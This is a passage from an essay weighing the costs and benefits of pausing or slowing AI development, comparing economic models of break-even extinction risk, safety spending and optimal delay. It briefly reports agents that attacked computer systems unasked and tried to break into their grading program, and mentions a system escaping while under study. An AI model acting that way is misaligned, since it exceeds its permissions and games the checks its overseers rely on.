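The calculation may still be too low, because 1.2 comes from the median and an expected value is the average over all the runs. For a one-year delay, the results range from 0.2 of annual GDP at the 5th percentile to 3.8 at the 95th, and when results are this skewed, a few very high values usually pull the average well above the median. The calculation could also be too high, because the model leaves out energy shortages, mass unemployment and most other things that could slow such an economy.

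Sytsma also calculates that staying in Tool World until 2045 would be justified if its safety were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP, depending on how much the decision-maker dislikes risk. He calls this a low bar when the danger is human extinction. The bar would be higher if the calculation ran past 2045, because the gap between the two economies would probably keep growing.

### How much of the benefit survives a training pause

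Supporters of a pause often reply that it would preserve most of AI's benefits. Rodriguez argues that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT as they do today, and current models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy. A Semafor columnist agrees that current abilities are enough for years of innovation and growth, if more data centers are built.

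Current users might even gain at first. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government could enforce a short pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power for serving outside customers, leaving none for improving models. Developers could also keep improving the software around an unchanged model, and customers would have time to learn to use it.

All this is a good reason to prefer a training pause to a ban on AI, but it doesn't by itself reduce the loss from a pause. People would go on using today's models with or without a pause, so that benefit appears in both rows of the table and cancels out. The loss is what better models would have added. It shrinks only if today's models, used well, could do much of what better ones would have done. If they could deliver a quarter of the yearly benefits of powerful AI, the loss in future B would fall from 2 units to 1.5.

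Two proposals from 2026 address the problem differently. One is a plan for a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years, which more than two dozen researchers published in October. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher who helped write it, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training requires certain chip operations that running a finished model does not. Under the plan, factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which would run existing models efficiently but be of no practical use for training. Governments could set up these chips to run only models that had passed safety tests.

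The plan could make existing AI cheaper to use. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three of the researchers describe chips that build a single model's design and learned values directly into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but they are a poor investment while new models keep replacing old ones. If that stopped, the chips would stay useful for longer. However, nobody can update a model built into a chip, so if users found a serious fault in it, the owner would have to replace the hardware. The plan also leaves room for internationally supervised sites where scientists could train models for declared research, which would preserve some of the benefits of better models.

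The other proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 that the group recommends as "Plan A". In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI keeps improving during those ten years, up to a ceiling that the two countries agree on and raise together. In the mid-2030s they hold the ceiling at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Huge numbers of AIs at that level then work on medicine, the economy and making still more capable AI safe.

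In the scenario's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70 percent a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that "We're not exactly de-growthers". The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that progress in Plan A's slow world would be much faster than in the fast world its opponents imagine. If they hope for a cancer cure by 2050, he writes, Plan A would deliver it by 2035.

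Plan A keeps most of the benefits because it allows most of the progress, so its growth figures don't apply to a pause at today's level. Sytsma's results show how large the difference might be. By 2045, his Tool World economy is 3 percent larger than one with no AI, and Agent World is 268 percent larger, so Tool World gets about 1 percent of Agent World's gain. The 1 percent figure is too pessimistic as a forecast for a pause in late 2026, because today's AI agents already do a good deal of work on their own, which Tool World rules out.

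His results do suggest that the benefits may come late and all at once. When AI makes up less than a quarter of the research workforce in the model, growth rises only slightly. When it makes up 90 percent or more, growth is eventually at least 25 percentage points higher than in Tool World. If the real economy works like this, a pause in future B gives up nearly all the benefits if it comes before AI's share is high enough to produce that jump in growth, and much less if it comes later. Opponents make a similar point when they compare a pause now to halting electricity in 1880, when people had their first electric lamps but most of the benefits were still to come.

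Plan A has a different weakness, which is that its growth figures depend on AI being close to transforming the economy. Alexander accepts this. He writes that if the world is only on course for a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of it really matters. Critics answer that it would matter, because the slowdown would then delay those inventions for nothing. That would be a loss, but a small one, for the same reason that a pause does little harm in future A. The larger doubt is political. The Semafor column compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set self-interest aside.

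### Who pays and who gains

The costs of a restriction fall unevenly, and some people profit from it. In one model of a two-year pause starting in 2028, American share prices immediately fall by 28 percent. The companies that develop the most advanced AI lose 69 percent of their value. Companies outside the AI industry lose 12 percent at first but recover almost all of it within a year. The exact numbers depend on guesses about how important AI will be by then, but it's plausible that the owners of AI companies would bear most of the loss.

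Adding this loss to the lost growth would count the same money twice. Share prices fall because investors expect smaller profits, and those profits are part of the growth that the pause delays.

Smaller companies fear that a freeze would give the market to the leading developers. The designers of the hardwired pause concede this, warning in Mint that those developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulation prevents them from exploiting their position. The leaders would also save the money they now spend on training.

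Most of the profit from higher prices would be a transfer from users to companies. Society as a whole loses when people who would have used AI at the lower price go without it, and when weaker competition leads to fewer improvements. A government could limit both losses by regulating prices or by making the leading companies license their models to competitors.

Whether a pause protects the leading companies depends on its design. A ban on all training, or on the chips needed for it, keeps every company roughly where it is, which benefits the leaders. A ceiling on abilities stops only the leaders, so companies below it can keep training and catch up. Under Plan A, competing companies would go on building models up to the same limit, so customers would have several similar products to choose from. Smaller companies must also be able to afford to comply with the ceiling, since spending on security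 or monitoring that hardly matters to OpenAI could ruin a start-up.

A restriction on a single company helps its rivals. While Anthropic had Fable 5 switched off, its customers had a reason to consider other providers. Critics of the Commerce Department's order said it gave Chinese developers of freely downloadable models time to catch up. OpenAI benefited less than it might have, because the US government asked it to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI complied but said such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

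Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because companies that don't compete on quality can charge the same price for worse products.

An agreement among AI companies to slow development harms customers only if competition would have given them better chatbots that were safe to use. But the companies are poorly placed to decide whether to risk that harm, since they may profit from a slowdown even in futures where it protects nobody. A public authority that set the limits itself would avoid some of this conflict of interest, though the companies would still have good reason to lobby for limits that suit them.

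## How much risk would justify giving up the benefits

A permanent decision is simpler to analyze than a two-year pause. Either developers build powerful AI now, with some chance that it kills everyone, or nobody ever builds it. No real government could bind its successors forever, but the exercise is useful because it leaves out how much waiting would help and considers only how much the benefits are worth compared with survival. Three sets of authors have calculated how high the chance of extinction would have to be before never building became the better choice, and their answers range from about 0.001 percent to 97 percent.

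### The break-even risk

The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which going ahead and holding back are equally good. Count extinction as zero. Let V₀ be the value of a future without AI, V₁ the value of a future in which AI goes well, and x the chance that AI kills everyone. Never building is worth V₀, and building is worth (1 − x) × V₁. The two are equal when

x = 1 − V₀ / V₁

The break-even risk is 50 percent if safe AI would make the future twice as good, and just under 5 percent if it would make the future 5 percent better.

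In the table of futures, a catastrophe is a loss of 100 units, so we can treat life without AI as worth 100. If safe AI would add 50 units over the whole future, the break-even risk is 1 − 100/150, or one third. A two-year pause gives up only 2 units when AI is safe, so a chance of about 1 percent of an avertable catastrophe was enough to justify it.

In the formula, x is the risk of catastrophe if AI becomes powerful. The chance of catastrophe with no restriction is 0.11 in the table, but that average includes future A, where AI stalls and there is no risk of catastrophe. The probability that AI becomes powerful is 0.60, so the risk if it does is 0.11/0.60, or about 18 percent. This number is only illustrative, like the others in the table, but we can compare it with the break-even risks below.

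All three calculations also assume that the ban holds. If it might backfire, as in future E, the break-even risk would be higher.

### What faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones supposes that AI could raise economic growth to 10 percent a year, about five times its usual rate in the United States. How much better that makes life depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When the coefficient is 1, known as logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has an upper limit.

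Jones also needs to put a dollar value on survival. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year.

In his first model, society decides how many years to run the AI. Each year adds 10 percent to consumption and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. At first, a year of life is worth six years' consumption, so a 1 percent chance of losing it is equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10 percent gain, so it makes sense to start. But a year of life is worth more to people as they get richer, and society should stop once it is worth ten years' consumption.

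With logarithmic utility, society reaches the stopping point after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and humanity has run a total risk of about one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, it reaches that point after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the expected loss in the first year is 12 percent, and society should never start, even with logarithmic utility.

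Jones's second model is the all-or-nothing choice. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. With AI it grows by 10 percent, but only if humanity survives a single gamble at the start. The case with a risk aversion of 2 is easy to check by hand. Well-being in any year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Today it is therefore 6, and it can never exceed 7. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, after allowing for births, and 1 percent of people die each year, which together shrink the weight of each later year by 2 percent. Adding up all future years gives

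total well-being = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g)

where g is the growth rate. The total is 325 with growth of 2 percent and about 342 with growth of 10 percent. The break-even risk is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9 percent.

Even unlimited consumption from the first day would raise the total only to 350 and the break-even risk only to 7.1 percent. Ordinary growth already provides 93 percent of that maximum, so AI can add little.

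With a risk aversion of 3, the break-even risk is 1.9 percent. Jones gives "2% or less" for both values of risk aversion in his 2025 slides, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, although only the figure for 3 is that low in the 2023 paper. He says in the slides that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, and that people who are already well off need more years to enjoy what they have.

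With nearly logarithmic utility, the highest risk worth accepting is 35 percent, or 93 percent if consumption becomes unlimited. If utility is exactly logarithmic, unlimited consumption justifies any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that unappealing and points out that much of the economic literature uses values above 1 for the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 under logarithmic utility.

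The break-even risk also varies from person to person. Poor people gain more from extra consumption than rich people do, so they should be more willing to accept the risk, but everyone has to take the same risk together.

### What longer life is worth

The break-even risk is much higher if AI also improves medicine. Jones supposes that AI halves the yearly death rate, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The break-even risk then rises from 4.9 percent to 29 percent with a risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9 percent to 26.5 percent with a risk aversion of 3.

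In this model, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Extinction takes away years of life and medicine adds them, so the loss and the gain are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". Nearly all of the increase in break-even risk comes from longer lives. If AI halved the death rate but growth stayed at 2 percent, the break-even risk at a risk aversion of 2 would still be about 26 percent.

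At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, the 18 percent risk from the table of futures is far too high if AI only makes people richer, but worth taking if AI also doubles their lifespans.

However, Jones compares AI with a world in which the death rate never falls. Medicine has been improving for a long time without powerful AI. If medicine alone would halve the death rate a few decades later than AI would, only the lower death rate during those decades counts as a benefit of AI, and the break-even risk would be lower.

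### Why one model allows almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter answer. In their model, AI raises growth from 1.75 percent a year to 30 percent if its goals match people's interests, and kills everyone at once if they don't. They use a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, and they leave out any effect on lifespans. The break-even risk is 0.28 percent, which one sentence in the paper misprints as 0.0028 percent. If the other settings stay the same, the break-even risk is 45 percent with logarithmic utility and about 0.001 percent with a risk aversion of 2.

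These results are puzzling next to Jones's. At a risk aversion of 1.5, Jones's formula gives a break-even risk of about 10 percent. Growth of 30 percent should raise the break-even risk, yet it is far lower in these results.

The explanation is the high value of life in Growiec and Prettner's model. They measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence level, below which people die, and their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. At that level, people already have 99.5 percent of all the well-being that consumption can ever give them, so AI could add almost nothing by raising consumption further. A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model.

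Nobody pays nearly that much for safety. If we put Jones's value of six into Growiec and Prettner's model and change nothing else, the break-even risk rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. The 0.28 percent figure is therefore a weak reason to give up AI, although 16 percent is still a demanding standard.

Growiec and Prettner list estimates of the chance of doom from under 0.01 percent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to over 95 percent, by Yudkowsky. A limit of 0.28 percent would rule out AI for nearly everyone on the list, including a group of professional-standard forecasters whose estimate is 0.38 percent. A limit of 16 percent falls inside the range of 10 to 25 percent that Growiec and Prettner attribute to Amodei. Some of these estimates also allow for the chance that nobody builds such an AI, so the risk if someone does build it would be higher.

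Growiec and Prettner also consider a danger that Jones leaves out, that an AI could start out safe and turn lethal later. For example, its goals might fit people's interests at first but be impossible to correct when circumstances change. In their baseline, they would accept about a 1.2 percent chance of extinction 50 years after such an AI takes over, compared with 0.28 percent for extinction on the first day. With a discount rate of 3 percent, a loss 50 years away counts for less than a quarter of the same loss today. They would accept even certain extinction in exchange for the growth if the extinction came at least 196 years later.

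### Where 97 percent comes from

Bostrom ignores consumption in his simplest model and counts only years of life. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If AI succeeds, he assumes, everyone could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely, which works out to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building AI now therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

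which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

The break-even risk depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. In the discussion under his paper, Bostrom says he picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the point. If AI added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the break-even risk would be 33 percent. Life after AI might be better as well as longer. If each year were worth twice as much as a year now, the break-even risk would rise to 98.6 percent for 1,400 years and 67 percent for 60.

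Bostrom's first calculation also gives a year of life in the 33rd century the same weight as next year. With a constant yearly death rate m and a discount rate r, a life is worth 1/(m + r) years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the 40 years shrink to about 18 and the 1,400 years to about 33, so the break-even risk drops from 97 percent to about 44 percent. This agrees with Bostrom's own results for that discount rate when safety research makes no progress: launching at once is best if the risk is 20 percent, and never launching is best if it is 50 percent.

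A person can doubt the 97 percent without discounting the future. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, though the bet is exactly fair in the simple model. In his later models, each extra year is worth less than the one before, as Jones assumes for consumption, but the value declines gently.

The other half of the comparison is open to the objection already raised against Jones. If ordinary medicine would eventually give people 80 more years instead of 40, then at a 3 percent discount rate the break-even risk would fall from 44 percent to about 28 percent.

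### The results side by side

The table lists the main results. The last row applies a discount rate to Bostrom's simple model.

| Source | Risk aversion | What safe AI brings | Discount rate | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | About 1 | 10% growth | 1% | 35% |
| Jones | 2 | 10% growth | 1% | 4.9% |
| Jones | 3 | 10% growth | 1% | 1.9% |
| Jones | 2 | 10% growth, half the death rate | 1% | 29% |
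| Jones | 3 | 10% growth, half the death rate | 1% | 26.5% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 1 | 30% growth | 3% | 45% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 1.5 | 30% growth | 3% | 0.28% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 2 | 30% growth | 3% | 0.001% |
| Bostrom | None | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 0% | 97% |
| Bostrom | None | 60 years of life instead of 40 | 0% | 33% |
| Bostrom | None | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 3% | 44% |

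Every break-even risk above 5 percent in the table depends on AI lengthening people's lives, except in the two rows with logarithmic or nearly logarithmic utility. Those two rows deserve less weight because Growiec and Prettner report that most estimates of individuals' risk aversion are above 1.

With Jones's value of life and a risk aversion between 1.5 and 3, the break-even risk is between 2 and 16 percent if AI only makes people richer, and about 25 percent or more if it also doubles their lifespans. The risk in the table of futures is 18 percent, which falls between these two results. So two people could agree on the danger and on how much they value their lives, and still disagree about building AI because only one of them expects it to double lifespans.

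### Whether people not yet born count

Bostrom's calculation takes a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of people who already exist count. On an impersonal view, people who might live in the future count too. Extinction is then far worse, because it also prevents every later generation from existing.

In Jones's model, the effect of lowering the discount rate until the distant future weighs almost as much as the present depends on whether AI lengthens lives. With unlimited consumption, no change in lifespans and a risk aversion of 2, the break-even risk falls from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent, and it approaches zero as the remaining discounting disappears. But when AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the break-even risk from 30 percent to 91 percent.

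The second result looks bizarre, partly because Jones holds the birth rate fixed. A lower death rate then makes the population grow faster forever, so the future with AI ends up with vastly more people. In a simpler example, he fixes the number of births each year and drops discounting. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population, and the break-even risk is 50 percent.

So even if we count future people, whether to build AI depends on what their lives would be like if nobody ever built it. If they would gradually get the same cures and wealth by other means, V₀ is close to V₁ and hardly any risk is worth taking. If AI is the only way to a much larger or longer-lived civilization, giving it up forever would be an enormous loss.

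The impersonal view has a much clearer implication for delay. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) uses this view to argue that very long delays can in theory be best. If a flourishing civilization could last a billion years, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1 percent of that, or 10 million years. A delay of a million years would give up only a tenth of that gain. On this view, the break-even risk could be high for giving up AI forever but is tiny for waiting. How long to wait depends on how fast safety improves.

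In 2013, Bostrom made the more extreme claim that cutting existential risk (the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential) by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million human lives. That holds if the future could contain at least 10¹⁶ people, over a million times as many as are alive today. Haggstrom recalls writing in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking this claim literally. Anyone who counts so many possible people faces the problem of whether such tiny probabilities should guide policy at all.

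### A break-even risk and an acceptable risk

Haggstrom, who cares about future generations, is just as uneasy about Bostrom's 2026 paper, which leaves those future people out. He accepts that Bostrom states this limit openly, but calls the statement a "deniability clause" because, in his view, it lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation, while policymakers may still act on them.

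Haggstrom also objects that the paper measures people's well-being instead of asking what they want. He expects that an ordinary person, asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 would be worth a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent. He may be right, but a first reaction to a strange question is poor evidence of what people would choose after thinking about it. Patients, for example, accept dangerous operations when they understand what will happen without them.

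Haggstrom faults Bostrom for saying nothing about consent, and this objection is harder to answer with a better model. A heart patient decides for himself whether to have surgery, but a developer who launches a superintelligent AI decides for everyone. Haggstrom thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he considers somewhat excessive. He would settle for a solid majority of the world's population. Calculating a break-even risk can't answer the consent objection, because the gamble can have a good average outcome even if most people would refuse it.

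In the discussion under the paper, Bostrom has replied to some of his critics that the simple model shows only that, on the stated assumptions, building superintelligence increases life expectancy at a risk of up to 97 percent, not that such a risk is "acceptable". He adds that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, but regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks its implications are worth working out. This is a reasonable defense of the exercise, but he encouraged the misreading by labeling these figures "Acceptable AI-risk" in the headings of the paper's first two tables.

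One critic in that discussion shows how much life expectancy leaves out by comparing Bostrom's gamble with a guaranteed outcome in which AI kills 97 percent of people and the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. Life expectancy is the same in both cases, yet almost everyone would find the guaranteed outcome monstrous. The critic argues that the gamble is worse, because it will probably leave nobody to have descendants. Bostrom replies that killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance of surviving. Both replies rely on values that the simple model leaves out.

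Jones acknowledges that his model has the same gap. It treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person faces the same chance of dying either way. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and Jones notes that giving weight to this feeling could lower the risk that society should accept.

### Spending money to lower the risk

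Besides building AI or never building it, a third option is to build it and spend heavily on making it safer. Jones asks in his 2025 slides how much that would be worth. He starts with the pandemic, when by his estimate the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. The median AI expert in a survey he cites puts the risk from AI at 5 percent.

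US agencies and economists commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. That would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP every year for two decades. This estimate gives no weight to future generations.

But the calculation assumes that the money would remove the risk, and nobody knows how far spending can reduce it. Jones's full model therefore includes some risk that no amount of spending can remove. In his baseline, this is half of the initial 1 percent risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest, leaving a risk of 0.75 percent.

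Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values for the size of the risk, the effect of spending, the value of life and the time available. On average, the best amount to spend was about 8 percent of GDP. When he raised the maximum initial risk from 2 percent to 10 percent, the average rose to about 21 percent of GDP. He thinks $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of US GDP, would be easy to justify. Growiec and Prettner also conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That conclusion doesn't depend on the extreme value they place on life, since Jones reaches it with a much lower one.

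Such spending could make AI worth building for someone whose break-even risk is a little below the actual risk. If it worked as well as in Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP would cut the 18 percent risk from the table of futures to 13.5 percent. That is low enough for someone with a break-even risk of 16 percent, but far too high for someone with a break-even risk of 4.9 percent. Even unlimited spending would cut the risk only to 9 percent, still too high for the second person.

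A company that pays for safety research bears the whole expense, while the benefit goes to everyone, so competing companies will tend to spend too little on it. Jones raises the possibility of taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research. The tax would also act as a mild restriction, since it would make training more expensive but leave most of the benefits of AI in place.

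In about a third of Jones's runs, the best amount to spend was zero, either because the risk was too small to justify the money or because it was larger but spending did too little to reduce it. A low optimal budget is reassuring only if the risk is small. If the risk is serious and money can't reduce it quickly, safety researchers may need more time instead, and Jones lists slowing down among the ways to reduce the risk.

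## How long a delay is worth its cost

Besides building powerful AI now or never, we could build it later, which is the option most people argue about. Waiting helps if safety research makes the system less dangerous in the meantime, but people go on dying of diseases that a safe system might have cured. Comparing these two effects gives a rule for how long to wait.

### A rule for when to stop waiting

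Suppose developers could launch a superintelligent system today, with probability p that it kills everyone. Safety research reduces p at a rate r per year, and people die of other causes at a rate m per year. To keep the algebra short, we ignore the years people live before the launch and consider only the chance that someone alive today survives both the wait and the launch.

That chance is the probability of living until the launch, multiplied by the probability 1 − p that the launch goes well. Waiting a little longer shrinks the first number at the rate m. It also lowers p by r × p per year, which raises the second number at a proportional rate of r × p / (1 − p). Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

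r × p / (1 − p) > m

The two sides become equal, and the wait should end, when the risk has fallen to

p = m / (m + r)

If the average person has 40 years left, m is 1/40, or 2.5 percent per year. With r = 0.1, developers should launch when the risk falls to 0.025/0.125, or 20 percent. A risk that starts at 50 percent falls to 0.5 × e^(−rt) after t years, so it takes about 9.2 years to reach 20 percent. The table gives the results for other rates of safety progress.

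| Safety progress (r) | Risk at which to launch | Best wait, starting from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71% | None |
| 0.03 | 45% | 3.2 years |
| 0.1 | 20% | 9.2 years |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 4.7 years |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.9 years |

The wait is longest, at a little over nine years, when r is about 0.08, and shorter when r is lower or higher. When r is 0.01, a year of research lowers a 50 percent risk by only half a percentage point. The chance of a good launch rises from 50 to 50.5 percent, a relative gain of 1 percent, but 2.5 percent of people die during the year. When r is 2, research removes nearly all the risk within two years, and a third year could save at most about 1 percent of people.

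Bostrom finds the same pattern in a fuller model that also counts the years people live before the launch. Counting those years lengthens the 9.2-year wait by only about three months, because he assumes that people would live about 1,400 years after a successful launch. Discounting the future matters more. If safety improves by 10 percent per year and the risk starts at 50 percent, a discount rate of 3 percent lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3.

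His model produces very long waits only when the risk is extreme and progress is slow. If the risk starts at 99 percent and falls by a thousandth of its value each year, the best wait is 58 years. By the model's formula, the launch would then still have a 93 percent chance of killing everyone. Few people would accept that risk. Like the 97 percent break-even risk, the result depends on assuming that life after the launch is extremely long and that future generations don't count.

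In the table of futures, the risk is 18 percent if AI becomes powerful. If we leave out future E, in which the pause backfires, the two-year pause lowers that risk to about 8 percent, so r is about 0.39. If research continued at that pace, the rule would give a best wait of about 2.9 years.

The table also treats a year's delay as 1 percent as bad as a catastrophe, whereas the rule uses 2.5 percent, the share of people who die each year. With the table's figure, the best wait is about five years. But if we include the backfires, the pause lowers the risk only from 18 percent to 15, and r drops to 0.1. With the rule's figure, the risk then falls too slowly to justify any wait.

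### Whose deaths set the price of waiting

The value of m depends on whose survival counts. A 2021 model that Bostrom cites applies the same rule to humanity, so m becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI causes human extinction. In that model, developers should wait while the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a good launch exceeds m.

If the yearly chance is 0.1 percent and r is again 0.1, developers should launch when the risk falls to about 1 percent instead of 20. Starting from a 50 percent risk, that takes 39 years instead of 9.2. So two people who agree on the danger and on the pace of safety research could still disagree by about 30 years on when to launch, because one wants to save people alive today and the other wants to preserve humanity.

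Even on the second view, the wait shouldn't last forever. If some danger of extinction remained every year, humanity would eventually die out without the protection that a safe superintelligence might provide. A government that feared for its own survival would also launch sooner than humanity as a whole should. If it put its yearly chance of being destroyed in a war at 1 percent, it would accept a launch risk of about 9 percent.

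Individuals disagree with one another for the same reason. With r = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50 percent, someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait 12.5 years. Someone with 10 years left should want to launch immediately, because waiting a year carries a 10 percent chance of dying before the launch. This is why Bostrom thinks the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch.

Bostrom thinks the poor should also favor a shorter wait, because they have less to lose and more to gain. The simple rule ignores the years before the launch, so quality of life doesn't affect its result, but it does matter in his fuller model. If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. People in poor countries also have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years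 between the richest and poorest countries.

Many people think public policy should give extra weight to the worst off. Bostrom argues that doing so would shorten the best delay further. He considers one view that favors a longer delay, on which about 70 years is a full life and further years add little. The young would then have the stronger claim, and they benefit from a longer wait.

He rejects this view because people who find extra years in old age unappealing may be thinking of illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

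The study is good evidence that old people value their remaining years. Bostrom's argument about the poor is weaker, because it assumes the benefits would reach them. If new treatments arrived in poor countries ten years later than in rich ones, poor people would face the full risk at launch but wait another decade for much of the benefit. Many of the oldest and sickest among them would die before the treatments arrived.

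People also care about more than their own survival. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, and a young man might want an earlier one for the sake of his parents. Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

Delaying superintelligence would do less harm if medicine improved without it. Bostrom imagines that the rate of aging will drop by 90 percent within five years. A 50-year delay would then carry a smaller risk of death than a ten-year delay does now. Supporters of a long pause therefore have a strong reason to exempt AI systems built for medical research.

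### What the extra time is for

The rule treats r as fixed, but the pace of safety research depends on which models are available to study. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei says that proposals to pause AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In terms of the rule, r was close to zero, so waiting would have achieved almost nothing.

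He thinks today's models are different because researchers can learn from them how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, so he believes one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. He gives no figure, but two years of research would remove 63 percent of the risk if r were 0.5 and only 18 percent if r were 0.1.

Amodei wants companies to slow down soon because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

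Extra time reduces the risk only if companies use it for safety work. The first step of Amodei's plan is for each leading company to give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has committed to this on its own. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

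If researchers learn more from more capable models, it may be better to save the extra time for later. Bostrom models this in several phases. Before a superintelligent system is ready, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, so safety improves at a moderate pace. Once it is ready but not yet in wide use, they can test the system itself and use its abilities to speed up their work. Progress then slows once they have solved the easiest problems.

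In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent per year for the first 0.3 years after the system is ready, 25 percent per year for the next year and 5 percent per year for the five years after that. The risk therefore falls by nearly half in about the first 16 months, and by less than a quarter of what remains over the next five years.

The best pause usually ends when one of these phases does. If the risk is 1 percent when the system becomes ready, no pause is worthwhile. The best pause lasts just under four months at a risk of 5 percent, about 16 months at 20 or 50 percent, and a little over six years at 80 percent or more.

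Bostrom also asks what developers should do if they can choose how quickly to reach that point. Suppose the system is five years away, safety improves by 5 percent per year until then, and the risk starts at 20 percent. Bostrom sums up his answer as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should build the system at once, if they can, and then pause for 16 months before launching it.

Amodei and Bostrom both expect better models to make safety research more productive. Amodei wants to slow down before models reach critical levels of ability, whereas Bostrom would hurry to build a system that is ready to launch, then stop just before launching it. Bostrom's plan depends on the burst of progress at the end, and he chose the figures of 70 and 25 percent to illustrate that burst. If studying the finished system taught researchers less than he assumes, there would be less reason to hurry.

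Bostrom's plan also requires developers to keep the finished system under control while they study it. He considers a version in which the yearly death rate doubles once such systems exist because the world becomes more dangerous. For a risk of 20 percent, the best pause then shrinks from 16 months to about seven. He treats this added danger as coming from the wider world, for example from new weapons or war, but the system under study might also escape.

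### Danger from having a system and danger from improving it

An AI system can be dangerous while developers wait to build a stronger one. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) separates two sources of danger. State hazard is the danger per month of having a system of a given ability in the world. The longer the system is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of each advance, which comes from training a stronger model whose behavior nobody yet knows.

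Walking across a lake on thin ice involves both kinds of danger, one from the time spent on the ice and the other from each new step. Standing still avoids only the danger from new steps.

A halt to training stops step hazard for as long as it lasts, but state hazard continues. If developers instead slow down and make the same advances over a longer period, total step hazard stays the same and total state hazard increases. Slowing down makes people safer only if researchers learn enough in the extra time to outweigh the longer exposure to state hazard.

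Gan measures both kinds of danger as a hazard rate, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already. These rates add up over time to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

For example, a hazard of 5 percent per month for a year adds up to 0.6, which gives a probability of about 45 percent.

Safety research lowers both hazards for every later model. Gan uses "productivity" to mean how much protection a given amount of research provides. It plays the same role as r in the waiting rule, and nobody has measured it. In one of his examples, a rule cuts a company's work on making models more capable from 50 percent of its computing power to 7.7 percent, which delays the most advanced model by a year. If safety research achieves nothing in that year, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

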